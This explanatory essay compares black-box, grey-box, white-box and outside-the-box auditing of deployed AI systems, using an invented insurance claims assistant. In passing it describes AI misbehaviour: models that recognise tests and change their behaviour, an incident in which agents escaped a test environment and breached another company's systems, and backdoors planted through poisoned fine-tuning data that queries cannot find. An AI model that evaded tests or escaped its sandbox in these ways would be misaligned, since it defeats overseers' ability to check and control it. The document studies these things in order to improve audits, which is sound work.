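# What black-box testing of deployed AI systems misses, and what deeper access reveals

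## The parts of a deployed AI system and the levels of access to them

Black-box testing, a term from software testing, means sending inputs to an AI system and judging it by its outputs. The tester doesn't see the system's internals, the data used to build it, or the machines that run it. People outside an AI company have usually examined its products this way. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) found in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that voluntary outside audits of the leading proprietary systems had, as far as was publicly known, relied mainly on black-box testing.

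Such tests can reveal a lot, and they examine the system as customers use it. People disagree about whether they reveal enough. That depends largely on where in the system a fault can occur, because a deployed AI system has many parts, different companies tend to control them, and a tester at the chat window interacts with all of them at once.

### From collected data to the chat window

Suppose an insurer wants an automated assistant for motor claims. A customer describes an accident in a chat window, and the assistant answers questions about the policy, gathers the details and opens a claim. The insurer pays an AI developer to use an existing language model and builds the assistant around it, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

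This insurer is invented, but the arrangement is common. Travelers (2026), a large US insurer, announced a similar assistant in February 2026 for customers who phone in car damage claims. OpenAI (2026), which supplied the models, reports that Travelers connected them to its claims infrastructure, orchestration systems and internal tools, and that the service expanded from eight states to the whole country within two months.

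Work on the assistant begins long before the insurer signs a contract. The developer's staff and contractors collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the text to a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units, and repeatedly adjusts the network so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The insurer takes no part in this work and often knows little about it, since many developers disclose little about their training data.

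Pretraining produces a file of numbers called weights. Suppose one unit of the model takes in two numbers, multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by −2, and adds the results. The multipliers are weights. If the inputs are 6 and 1, the unit computes 3 − 2 and passes on 1. That 1 is an activation, an intermediate value the model computes while processing an input. The model computes new activations for every message, using the same weights for every customer.

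A gradient is the rate at which a result changes when a number that feeds into it changes slightly. Here the unit's output rises by 0.5 when the first input goes up by 1, and by 6 when the first weight goes up by 1. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to determine which way to adjust them. Testers and attackers can use gradients with respect to the inputs to find changes to a message that would push the model toward a chosen answer. The terms mean the same thing in a large model with billions of weights.

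A pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The developer uses sample answers and human ratings of the model's replies, partly to make the model useful and partly to suppress harmful output. The insurer then asks for further fine-tuning and sends the developer a few thousand past claims conversations, and the developer trains a copy of the model on them. The insurer now controls some of the training data but doesn't hold the weights, which stay on the developer's servers.

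The serving stack is the software and hardware that load those weights onto chips, route each customer's request to them and return the reply. Here the developer runs the stack, perhaps on machines it rents from a cloud company, and the insurer reaches it through an API, a programming interface that accepts text and returns text.

Most of the rest belongs to the insurer. Its staff write the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software puts before every conversation. They also keep a store of policy wordings and claims guidelines. When a customer asks about windscreen cover, a search program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The staff also connect tools that the model can use to look up a policy, open a claim or authorise a small payment.

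Language models do not receive instructions and data through separate channels, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out. The system prompt, the retrieved passages and the customer's words all arrive at this stage as one stretch of text. This matters a great deal for security because the model can treat a sentence in a stored document as an instruction.

The developer runs a filter that blocks harmful inputs and outputs, and the insurer adds another that blocks any reply containing a different customer's personal details. An answer appears in the chat window only after it passes both filters. The customer controls only what they type or upload.

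The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "model" for the trained network and "system" for the product that combines it with other components, so GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. A user can't see these components separately in the chat window. If the assistant declines to discuss a claim, the refusal may come from the developer's fine-tuning, a line in the insurer's system prompt or a filter. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access doesn't allow the filters to be studied separately from the rest of the system.

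### Where someone could tamper

In security engineering, a system's *attack surface* is every point on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out, according to NIST's online glossary. For the claims assistant, the obvious points are the chat window and the photo upload, but the surface also includes the websites in the pretraining data, the archive of old claims conversations, the file of weights, the serving software, the document store and the tools. Customers never touch most of these, but other people do. For example, a repair garage whose invoices end up in the document store can put text into the model's input without opening a chat.

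Data poisoning means putting material into training data to change what a model learns. For example, a dishonest claims handler who knows that the insurer will send its archive to the developer for fine-tuning might alter some of the old conversations so that a claim containing a certain odd expression always ends in payment. If the tampering works, the finished assistant handles ordinary claims correctly but recommends payment whenever the expression appears. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the expression is its trigger, which NIST also calls a "backdoor pattern". A trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people will come across it by accident and become suspicious.

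Poisoning and backdoors often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The handler might instead have altered the archive so that the assistant undervalues every claim from one town. That would be poisoning without a trigger, and anyone who compared enough claims across towns could notice it. An attacker who can change the weights or the training code directly can also add a backdoor without poisoning the data. NIST calls attacks that work through control of the model itself "model poisoning", and includes cases where a company adopts a third party's model that already contains a backdoor.

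The handler's rule is in the values of the weights, and in the altered conversations if the insurer has kept them, so nobody would find it by reading the assistant's software.

### Evaluations, red-team exercises and audits

The insurer could look for such a fault through an evaluation, a red-team exercise or an audit, terms that people often confuse. An evaluation measures how a system performs on a chosen set of tasks, such as how many of a thousand sample claims it handles correctly. A red-team exercise is a structured search for flaws, often using an attacker's methods. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a stated claim, scope and set of criteria, where the evidence can include logs, data, documentation and development records as well as test results.

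An audit's scope can determine its outcome. An auditor who examines only the model will miss problems in the insurer's document store, however serious. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) therefore lists "operational audits" as a separate category. These audits cover data pipelines, logging and reliability, because failures can arise in the parts around a model or in how those parts fit together.

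### Four levels of access

Any of these exercises can reveal only as much as the tester's access allows. Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing and added outside-the-box.

With black-box access, the tester designs inputs, sends them and analyses the outputs. If the insurer hires a firm and gives it only a customer account, the firm has this kind of access.

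Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. It may include some activations, the embeddings (the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its input), or the sampling probabilities (the probability the model assigned to each possible next word). A reply of "approve" looks the same on the screen whether the model gave that word a probability of 99 per cent or 51 per cent, but a tester with the probabilities knows which claims were close calls.

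White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune it. Giving an outsider this access normally means giving them a copy of a very expensive product. Casper and colleagues therefore describe a variant called de facto white-box access, which lets the tester run any white-box procedure indirectly, for example through an API, without being able to copy the weights. They class it as a form of grey-box access very close to white-box.

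Outside-the-box access is access to information about how people built the system and how they run it. This can include methods, source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. It can range from a model card (the short summary that a developer publishes with a model) to a complete record of training and testing.

Outside-the-box access is independent of white-box access, although it comes last in the list. Someone can read the insurer's whole fine-tuning archive without ever sending the assistant a message, or hold the weights without knowing anything about the archive. The table below, condensed from one by Casper and colleagues, lists the tests that each kind of access permits on its own.

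| Kind of test | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets; attacks written by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks transferred from another model; automated search without gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by sampling probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks that use gradients, alone or with other methods | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
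| Attacks on internal activations; study of internal mechanisms | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Review of data, methods and source code; tests that complement the developer's own | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In this table, an attack is an input or a change to the model's internal values that a tester designs to make the system fail. To transfer an attack, the tester develops it on a different model whose weights are available, then tries it on the target. Gradients make the search for attacks far more direct. A tester without access to them can only estimate them from many queries, as one could estimate the 0.5 in the single unit above by raising the input and watching the output. Fine-tuning counts as a test because a short round of retraining can bring back a harmful ability that the developer tried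 to remove.

The grey-box column covers only access to sampling probabilities, which Casper and colleagues chose because it is common. Their definition of grey-box access also allows for some activations, and a tester who had those could presumably attempt part of the internal analysis that the table rules out.

In Vadlamani and colleagues' account, a company's own teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users have only black-box access. This is a sketch of typical arrangements, not a survey, and access can differ from one part of a system to the next. The claims assistant's developer, for example, has white-box access to the model but may never have seen the insurer's document store, while the insurer knows its document store thoroughly but cannot inspect the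 model's internals.

### Two meanings of "grey-box"

Some researchers call the insurer's position grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a paper on how to investigate AI systems after something has gone wrong, uses the term for an investigator who has the records of a deployment but not the weights or the training data. These records are the logs, the prompts in force, the retrieval store, the records of tool calls and the configuration. The paper's standard case is a business that runs another company's model.

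This differs from partial sight of a model's internals, which is what Casper and colleagues mean by grey-box access, and neither kind of access includes the other. A tester with sampling probabilities can see how close the model came to a different answer, but not which policy document the search program supplied. The insurer can look up the document but may have no way to get the probabilities. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, much of what the insurer holds would count as outside-the-box information, under deployment details. The two kinds can be distinguished as "grey-box access to the model", meaning partial sight of its internals, and "grey-box access to the deployment", meaning access to the operator's logs, prompts, retrieval store and tool records.

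Sources also define "white-box" and "grey-box" differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count training data as part of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes the ability to fine-tune a model as grey-box, though in the table above it requires at least de facto white-box access. NIST uses "gray-box" to describe what an attacker knows, and one of its examples is an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Casper and colleagues would call that level of access white-box.

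A scenario used throughout Dehghantanha and Homayoun's paper shows what an investigator can learn from grey-box access to the deployment. A financial advice firm runs an assistant on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant starts to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can use its logs and retrieval store to show that the suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured, which supports a finding of medium confidence. The model's provider has the weights and the fine-tuning data, and links the steering to poisoned examples with high confidence. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the harm is systematic, but cannot tell whether the model or something in the input caused it, so its conclusion carries low confidence.

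The authors wrote the scenario, so the grades illustrate their view of access but do not test it. The regulator's place in it still matters because Vadlamani and colleagues expect regulators to have grey-box or white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define access by what an investigator can actually obtain in a given case, regardless of the investigator's office. That seems the safer rule, since being a regulator does not by itself give access to the fine-tuning data.

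## Three views of what a test must reach

Suppose the insurer hires an outside firm to check its claims assistant before launch. The firm first has to decide what access to ask for. Some specialists would ask for a customer account and a large query allowance. Others would want the model's weights and activations. Still others would start with the archive of old claims conversations and talk to the people who prepared it for fine-tuning.

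Few people hold only one of these positions, and Casper and colleagues defend two of them in the same paper. But each position rests on its own reasons, and the firm can learn from those reasons which faults it could miss.

### Testing through the interface

Customers will use the assistant through its interface, and many attackers will have no other access. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) argue in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that testers should concentrate on the complete product and the methods real attackers use. Microsoft's AI Red Team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024.

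One of their eight lessons is that attackers don't need to compute gradients to break an AI system. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. Gradient methods take a lot of computation and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. The model is only one component of a product, and the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several components. The team cites a study of web pages that had evaded a machine-learning phishing detector. In 100 suspicious cases, the attackers had relied on simple alterations and their knowledge of phishing.

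The team advises testers to start from the harm a product could do and work backwards. The same language model might help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a mistake could do far more damage. Inspecting the model's weights would give the same result for both products. In one operation, the team examined a service that used generative AI to process videos and found that an outdated component outside the model could give attackers access to internal resources. Studying the model would not have revealed this flaw.

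Some faults consist entirely of outputs. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts about people such as a boss and a secretary without giving their genders, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. A generator that draws nearly every boss as a man is biased, whatever its internals look like.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, puts such requirements in mathematical form. Call the system *f* and write the requirement as a function *g*, so that the system complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. If a rule allows the approval rates for two groups to differ by at most η, then

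*g*(*f*) = |approval rate for group 1 − approval rate for group 2| − η.

Every term on the right is either a rate of outputs or a limit set by the rule. Suppose the claims assistant approves 72 per cent of test claims from one town and 65 per cent of comparable claims from another, and the rule allows a gap of 5 points. Then *g*(*f*) is 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02, so the gap is 2 points over the limit. If the firm sent only 300 claims from each town, the margin of error on the gap would be about 7 points, and the test could not establish a breach. With 10,000 claims from each town, the margin falls to about 1.3 points, which is enough to establish the breach without access to the weights.

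Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, expect extra queries to help a fairness audit more than a view of the model's internals. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to measure it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* applies this argument to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The paper finds no clear need for more than black-box access, given suitable test data, because the law concerns outcomes.

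Deeper access would also not settle every dispute about fairness. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positives, the people it wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard, calibration across groups. Access to the model's internals would not have resolved their disagreement about what fairness required.

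Testing through the interface also has practical advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that such testing reveals little about trade secrets and private data, and lets auditors try extreme cases before they arise in real life. The same procedure works on models of different designs, so auditors can standardise it and keep using it when a developer changes the architecture. Auditors can also run the same thousand job applications through an AI system as often as they like. Doing this with a human hiring department would be a burden, and its staff could misreport their preferences. Documents about a system can't replace such tests, because models with the same design can behave very differently once trained. The paper therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and accepts that some audits need more.

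Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union on a draft of the AI Act. According to a footnote in Casper and colleagues' paper, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

Google had a point about source code, since the dishonest claims handler's rule wouldn't appear there. But that is a reason to examine the weights and the archive instead, and it doesn't show that outputs are enough.

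The industry has kept up its opposition. DIGITALEUROPE, a European technology trade association, headed a section of its *Digital simplification package AI* (2025) "Remove source code access provisions". But for general-purpose models, the European Commission can now request source code, weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have, under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

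Bullwinkel and colleagues offer their lesson about gradients as advice on where testers should spend their time, not as an argument that companies should refuse such requests. They acknowledge that when a prompt produces a harmful reply, the team may not know how likely the same thing is to happen again, and has little insight into why the prompt worked or what other prompts would. Repeating the prompt can answer only the first question. They also mention a flaw that no conversation with a chatbot would reveal. Other researchers showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, because the traffic exposed the lengths of the pieces of text.

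*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* concedes that a trained model gives no insight into its developers' process and reasoning, which matters because much of US law considers intent. It also describes black-box audit results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but that holds only if the auditor tests the system that customers use and the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

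### Opening the model

Casper and colleagues start from the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ messages of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far more sensible ones than a tester could send. Testers can still estimate average behavior well, because a good sample resembles the rest, but the worst case is much harder to find.

The formula above shows the difference. To limit the worst harm a system can do, an auditor replaces the difference between two averages with a maximum over all the inputs in question:

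*g*(*f*) = max (harm of the output) − η.

One bad input is enough to violate this requirement. Suppose the planted rule in the claims assistant affects one claim in a million. A firm that sent 10,000 randomly chosen claims would have a 99 per cent chance of never seeing it, and the approval rates would look normal. To do better, the firm has to guess which kinds of claims the rule affects. Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training).

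Queries can therefore show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can rule one out. How much this matters depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a statistical test of a starting presumption. If auditors presume that a system complies until shown otherwise, the company gains nothing by giving them more evidence. If they presume that it doesn't comply, the company has to convince them, which gives it a reason to allow deeper access to the model.

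Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' biases, as an example of what auditors could then test. An auditor might want to know whether a model changes its answers when users reveal that they are conservative or liberal. An auditor who can only query the model has to compare example conversations, but one who can see its activations, the model's internal values, can train a small classifier on them to tell the two kinds of user apart. If no classifier can do this, the model seems not to represent the user's politics and so can't adjust its answers to them. This is stronger evidence against sycophancy than many conversations in which the model showed none.

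The inference has limits, since a classifier can fail just because it is a poor one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also note that a simple classifier shows only what information someone can extract from the activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

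Testers can also attack a model by changing its activations. A message can affect the model's answer only through the activations it produces, and a tester who alters them directly can put the model into states that nobody yet knows how to reach with words. If the model still behaves well, the tester has checked for some failures that a search through messages would probably have missed. Casper and colleagues say this can give stronger assurance about worst-case behaviour, though the methods were still being developed when they wrote.

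They have several other objections to relying on queries, including that a tester can't study the filters and the model separately. If the insurer's output filter blocks every harmful reply, the firm can't say what would happen if the insurer loosened the filter or an attacker found a way past it.

Results also depend on which inputs the tester chooses. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. For example, the assistant could undervalue one town's theft claims and overvalue its windscreen claims. If the two errors cancelled out, a test that compared only average payments would miss them.

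A developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to those cases and leave the flaw in place. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal as an example of such manipulation in another industry. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and made the cars run cleaner during it than on the road. The inspectors measured the exhaust correctly, but they would have had to examine the software to learn why the figures were so good.

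Querying a system also gives limited help in repairing it or explaining its decisions. A developer who knows only that certain prompts cause trouble can retrain the model on those prompts, but that may not fix the underlying cause. A customer whose claim the assistant rejects may want to know why, and in some jurisdictions may have a right to an explanation. Casper and colleagues report that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions.

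None of this requires a company to hand over its model's weights, because de facto white-box access would be enough. Casper and colleagues also describe technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes its middle level of access as already "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

### Which of these arguments still hold in 2026

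The argument from the number of inputs still holds. Automated tools, which Microsoft's team relies on, let testers send far more queries than they could by hand, but even a million times as many queries would cover a negligible fraction of something like 10⁸⁰ possible inputs. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defences against backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, judges that black-box evaluations are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors.

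Known test cases are now a more serious worry, because a model can do well on a test for the wrong reasons without anybody cheating. Test questions can end up in the pretraining text, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a single copy of a test there can inflate a model's score. They also cite work on evaluation awareness, in which models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected the test, but a language model may learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it.

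Barez and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. Two models can give the same answers even though one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails when conditions change. Some models also keep changing after release, so a test result may describe an earlier version. This second problem affects every kind of audit, including inspection of the model's weights.

The objection about separate components is a weaker argument for opening the model than it seems, because a developer could solve much of the problem without revealing any weights. It could give testers a version of the product without its filters, or tell them how the filters work. The insurer built its own filter, so it can already test that filter separately.

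An auditor with white-box access still has to decide which lies or biases to look for, and that choice affects what the audit finds. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on language models' internal values, and the detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data.

The claim that white-box access gives testers better attacks has held up least well. Casper and colleagues had already accepted that some black-box methods were competitive against language models and that people wrote some of the most effective attacks by hand, although they expected white-box attacks to find different failures. *AuditBench* (2026), a comparison of auditing tools on models with known hidden behaviours, found that well-supported black-box tools did best overall. The better argument for white-box access now is that queries can't rule out rare behaviour and that a model may recognise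 a test.

How much of a model's internals an auditor needs to see depends on the question. In one of Goyal and colleagues' tasks, the auditor has to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, because a yes or no looks the same whichever input produced it. Access to the internals helped a great deal. When the task was to detect lies by language models, most of the benefit came from the first layer of activations that the auditor could see, and further layers usually added little. This suggests that a company could sometimes give auditors most of what they need through partial access.

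People who favour opening the model also make large concessions. Casper and colleagues call white-box and thorough outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit, and they describe the thorough analysis of large models as an open problem. Barez and colleagues observe that many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms will make it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) distinguishes access from usable evidence and examines whether audit reports rely on internal evidence that belongs to the wrong case. Such a report could be misleading even if the auditor had every activation in the model.

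### Examining how people made the system and run it

Suppose the firm gets the weights of the claims assistant, and its analysts establish that the model undervalues claims from one town. They still don't know why, because three different histories could produce much the same weights. A dishonest handler may have altered the archive, the archive may accurately record claims that the insurer's staff undervalued for years, or an engineer may have mislabelled some files. The insurer would need to call the police in the first case, review its past decisions in the second and correct a data error in the third.

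*AIBoMGen* (2026) points out that a model itself rarely reveals where, how and on what data it was trained, although users need those facts to judge whether it is safe to use. The paper presents a platform that records the datasets, settings, software environment and results during training. The platform acts as a neutral observer, so the record doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

Casper and colleagues also support this kind of access, partly because it improves the other tests. An auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group wrote a model's training examples knows which biases to look for. An auditor who has read the developer's internal test results can concentrate on what those tests left out. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that earlier checks had overlooked. Auditors can also learn from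 records whether a developer knew about a problem and how it responded, and developers may take fewer risks if they expect an auditor to read them.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testers should start much earlier than most do. They trace red-teaming to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, and to Cold War simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. They think such exercises are meant to challenge a plan's assumptions, ideally before anyone commits to it. Companies that test only what they have already built lose much of that benefit.

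The authors distinguish red-teaming of the model from red-teaming of the whole system, and divide the second into seven stages. Applied to the claims assistant, their questions would run roughly like this:

| Stage | What a red team might ask |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does the insurer need AI for this job, and what must the assistant never do? |
| Design | Will staff rely on it too much, and can they oversee it in practice? |
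| Data | Who collected the old conversations, who could have altered them, and which customers do they leave out? |
| Development | Could someone change the weights without permission, or slip something into a software library that the engineers use? |
| Deployment | How do new versions reach the servers, and what happens if an update fails? |
| Maintenance | Would anyone notice a slow decline in accuracy, or do staff ignore the alarms because there are too many? |
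| Retirement | What happens to the customer data in the backups, and which other systems still depend on the assistant? |

A firm with only a customer account could look into a few of these. For instance, it could repeat its tests every month and watch for a decline, but it could not find out who had been able to edit the archive.

Other writers favour an early start for different reasons. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) recommends it to reduce the cost of assurance, especially while a company is still deciding what value the system would have. *AI Integrity* calls for developers to run both black-box and white-box tests on every checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, alongside audits of the training data. If a suspicious behaviour appears between two checkpoints, the developer has a much shorter stretch of training to search.

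Vadlamani and colleagues extend the argument to systems already in use, because customers change how they use a product and the data it receives can drift away from the data it learned from. They want auditors to keep checking whether a deployed system stays within set limits, and to allow for uncertainty in each measurement. A single test before launch can't detect these later changes, however much access the testers have.

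The main weakness of relying on records is that they don't show how the finished system behaves. An auditor could approve every file in the fine-tuning archive and setting in the training run, and the assistant might still give a customer terrible advice. Majumdar and colleagues accept this and consider tests of the model necessary alongside the seven stages. They also admit that their approach requires organisational changes and tools that don't yet exist, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour is partly random. *AIBoMGen*'s record covers only the training step, so it wouldn't show how the insurer collected its conversations.

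An auditor can send the same thousand claims to two rival assistants and compare their scores. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* expects practitioners to use judgement in adapting the process to each case, which may suit the case better but also makes it harder to compare companies' results.

Outsiders also depend on the company for most of what they see. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they had less access to it than an ordinary customer has to a product.

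### Five questions on which the views part

All sides in this debate agree that testers should keep querying the finished product, but they disagree about what else testers need. Whether companies can safely give outsiders deeper access, and who can require them to, is urgent only if that access reveals something worth the trouble. Whether it does depends on five questions.

1. Can queries find a behaviour that someone has hidden? Testers who work through the interface can use skill and automation to search the likeliest places. Whoever planted the behaviour can choose a trigger that no tester would think of, and cryptographers have designed backdoors that no practical number of queries would expose.

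2. Does tampering with data or training leave visible traces in the outputs? If it usually does, broad testing of the finished assistant might catch the dishonest claims handler. If it doesn't, someone has to check the archive and the record of who changed it.

3. How much of the danger lies in the software that trains, stores and serves the model? Microsoft's team found one such flaw by testing a whole product. Other flaws may lie where neither a customer's messages nor an inspection of the weights would reach them.

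4. Is the system that the testers examined the one people use? A developer can change the weights, the filters or the system prompt after a test, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. A good result would then be true of the test and wrong about the product.

5. Does looking inside a model find more than questioning it? The fair comparison is with the best questioning available, by people or software that know what they are doing. If white-box tools add little to that, the case for opening models rests on a few special kinds of fault.

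## Whether queries can find a behaviour that someone has hidden

A firm that sends the claims assistant 10,000 random claims will almost certainly miss a planted rule that affects one claim in a million. Sending more claims or choosing them more cleverly helps against some faults, but a skilled attacker can make both methods nearly useless.

### How many queries a rare trigger takes

Suppose a trigger appears in a random test query with probability ε. One query misses it with probability 1 − ε, and *m* independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. For small ε this is almost exactly exp(−*m*ε), where exp is the exponential function. A tester who wants to find the trigger with probability 1 − η needs the chance of missing it to fall to η, which happens when

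*m* ≈ ln(1/η) / ε.

For a one-in-a-million trigger and a 95 per cent chance of finding it, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the firm needs about 3 million queries. At one query a second, that would take five weeks. The trigger turns up after a million queries on average, but a firm that stopped there would have a 37 per cent chance of never having seen it.

By the same formula, if 10,000 random queries produce no bad response, the firm can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. A chatbot that handles 10 million requests a day could pass this test and still give 3,000 bad responses a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the firm would need 30 million queries without a bad response.

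These figures assume that the tester recognises a bad response. An insult to a customer is easy to recognise, but a payment that the assistant should have refused looks like any other unless somebody works out what the correct decision was. If reviewers catch only half of the bad decisions, the firm needs twice as many queries.

Testers can do much better than random sampling when a fault comes in degrees. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method sends random prompts, keeps the ones that led to the most extreme answers, tries variations on those, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, six rounds reach answers that only one random prompt in a million (0.1⁶) would produce. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. They used it on ten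 open-weight models and, for overlong answers, on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Eshra and colleagues use prompts that are artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary. The resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. OpenAI estimates such rates by simulating deployment, but reports that its method loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

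The search works because a tester who gets a fairly long answer can infer that a similar query may produce a very long one. With a planted trigger, there may be no such clue. If the dishonest claims handler's rule applies only to one exact expression, a claim with a nearly identical one gets an ordinary decision, and the tester learns almost nothing from it.

### Behaviours that are rare in tests and common in use

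So far we have assumed that the trigger is equally common in testing and in real use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, drops this assumption. Let ε be the share of test queries that set off the behaviour, and δ the share of real ones. The two can differ without any bad intent. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then used in a snowy region. The shares would also differ if a model recognised tests, or if a fraud ring put the handler's odd expression into every claim it filed.

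The tester wants to estimate the system's risk, meaning the average harm per request on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *L* be the difference in average harm between requests that set off the behaviour and requests that don't. Srivastava proves that for a tester who draws *m* random test queries, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose ε is one in a million, δ is 0.1, *L* is 1 and the tester sends 10,000 queries. The first factor is 0.025 and the second is 0.99, so the expected error is at least about 0.025. Ten times as many queries would lower this minimum only to about 0.023.

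To see why, imagine two assistants, one harmless and one that does the maximum harm whenever the trigger appears. Their true risks are 0 and 0.1. In 99 tests out of 100, the tester sees nothing that distinguishes them and has to give both the same estimate. An estimate of 0 is correct for the first and wrong by 0.1 for the second. The safest estimate is 0.05, which is wrong by 0.05 either way. Srivastava's proof uses a more general inequality, which guarantees an error at least half that size.

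This alarming bound depends on the tester having no sample of real requests. If the insurer gave the firm a random selection from its logs, one request in ten would contain the trigger, and about 30 queries would have a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once. The firm would need grey-box access to the deployment for this, but not the model's weights.

Srivastava also presents white-box testing as a way round the problem, but the comparison is unfair because the theorem gives the white-box tester samples of real requests, which the black-box tester never gets. The white-box tester also has a probe, a tool that reads the model's internals to detect whether the behaviour is active. Even with a perfect probe, the theorem's formula requires about 158,000 samples to estimate the risk to within 0.025 with 95 per cent confidence. By the same inequality that Srivastava uses, a tester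 who had real requests but no probe could get that estimate from about 3,000 samples by averaging the harm in the responses. The white-box tester's advantage in this estimate therefore comes from the samples, and the probe adds nothing.

Good testers don't choose their queries at random anyway. They look at each response and decide what to try next. Srivastava has a separate bound for such adaptive testers:

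(ε*L*/4) × (1 − *m*ε).

With the same numbers, this bound is about 0.00000025, 100,000 times smaller than the first. In the proof, triggers are placed at random among all possible inputs to prevent a clever tester from working out where they are. Every query then has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a trigger, however the tester chose it. But a real customer's request has the same chance on average, so the behaviour can't be common in use, and the difference in risk between the two assistants falls from 0.1 to 0.000001.

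Srivastava explains this. The theorem still shows that choosing queries cleverly doesn't help a tester find triggers scattered in this way, and that 10,000 queries have at most a 1 per cent chance of finding one. But it doesn't show that an adaptive tester will badly misjudge a system's risk.

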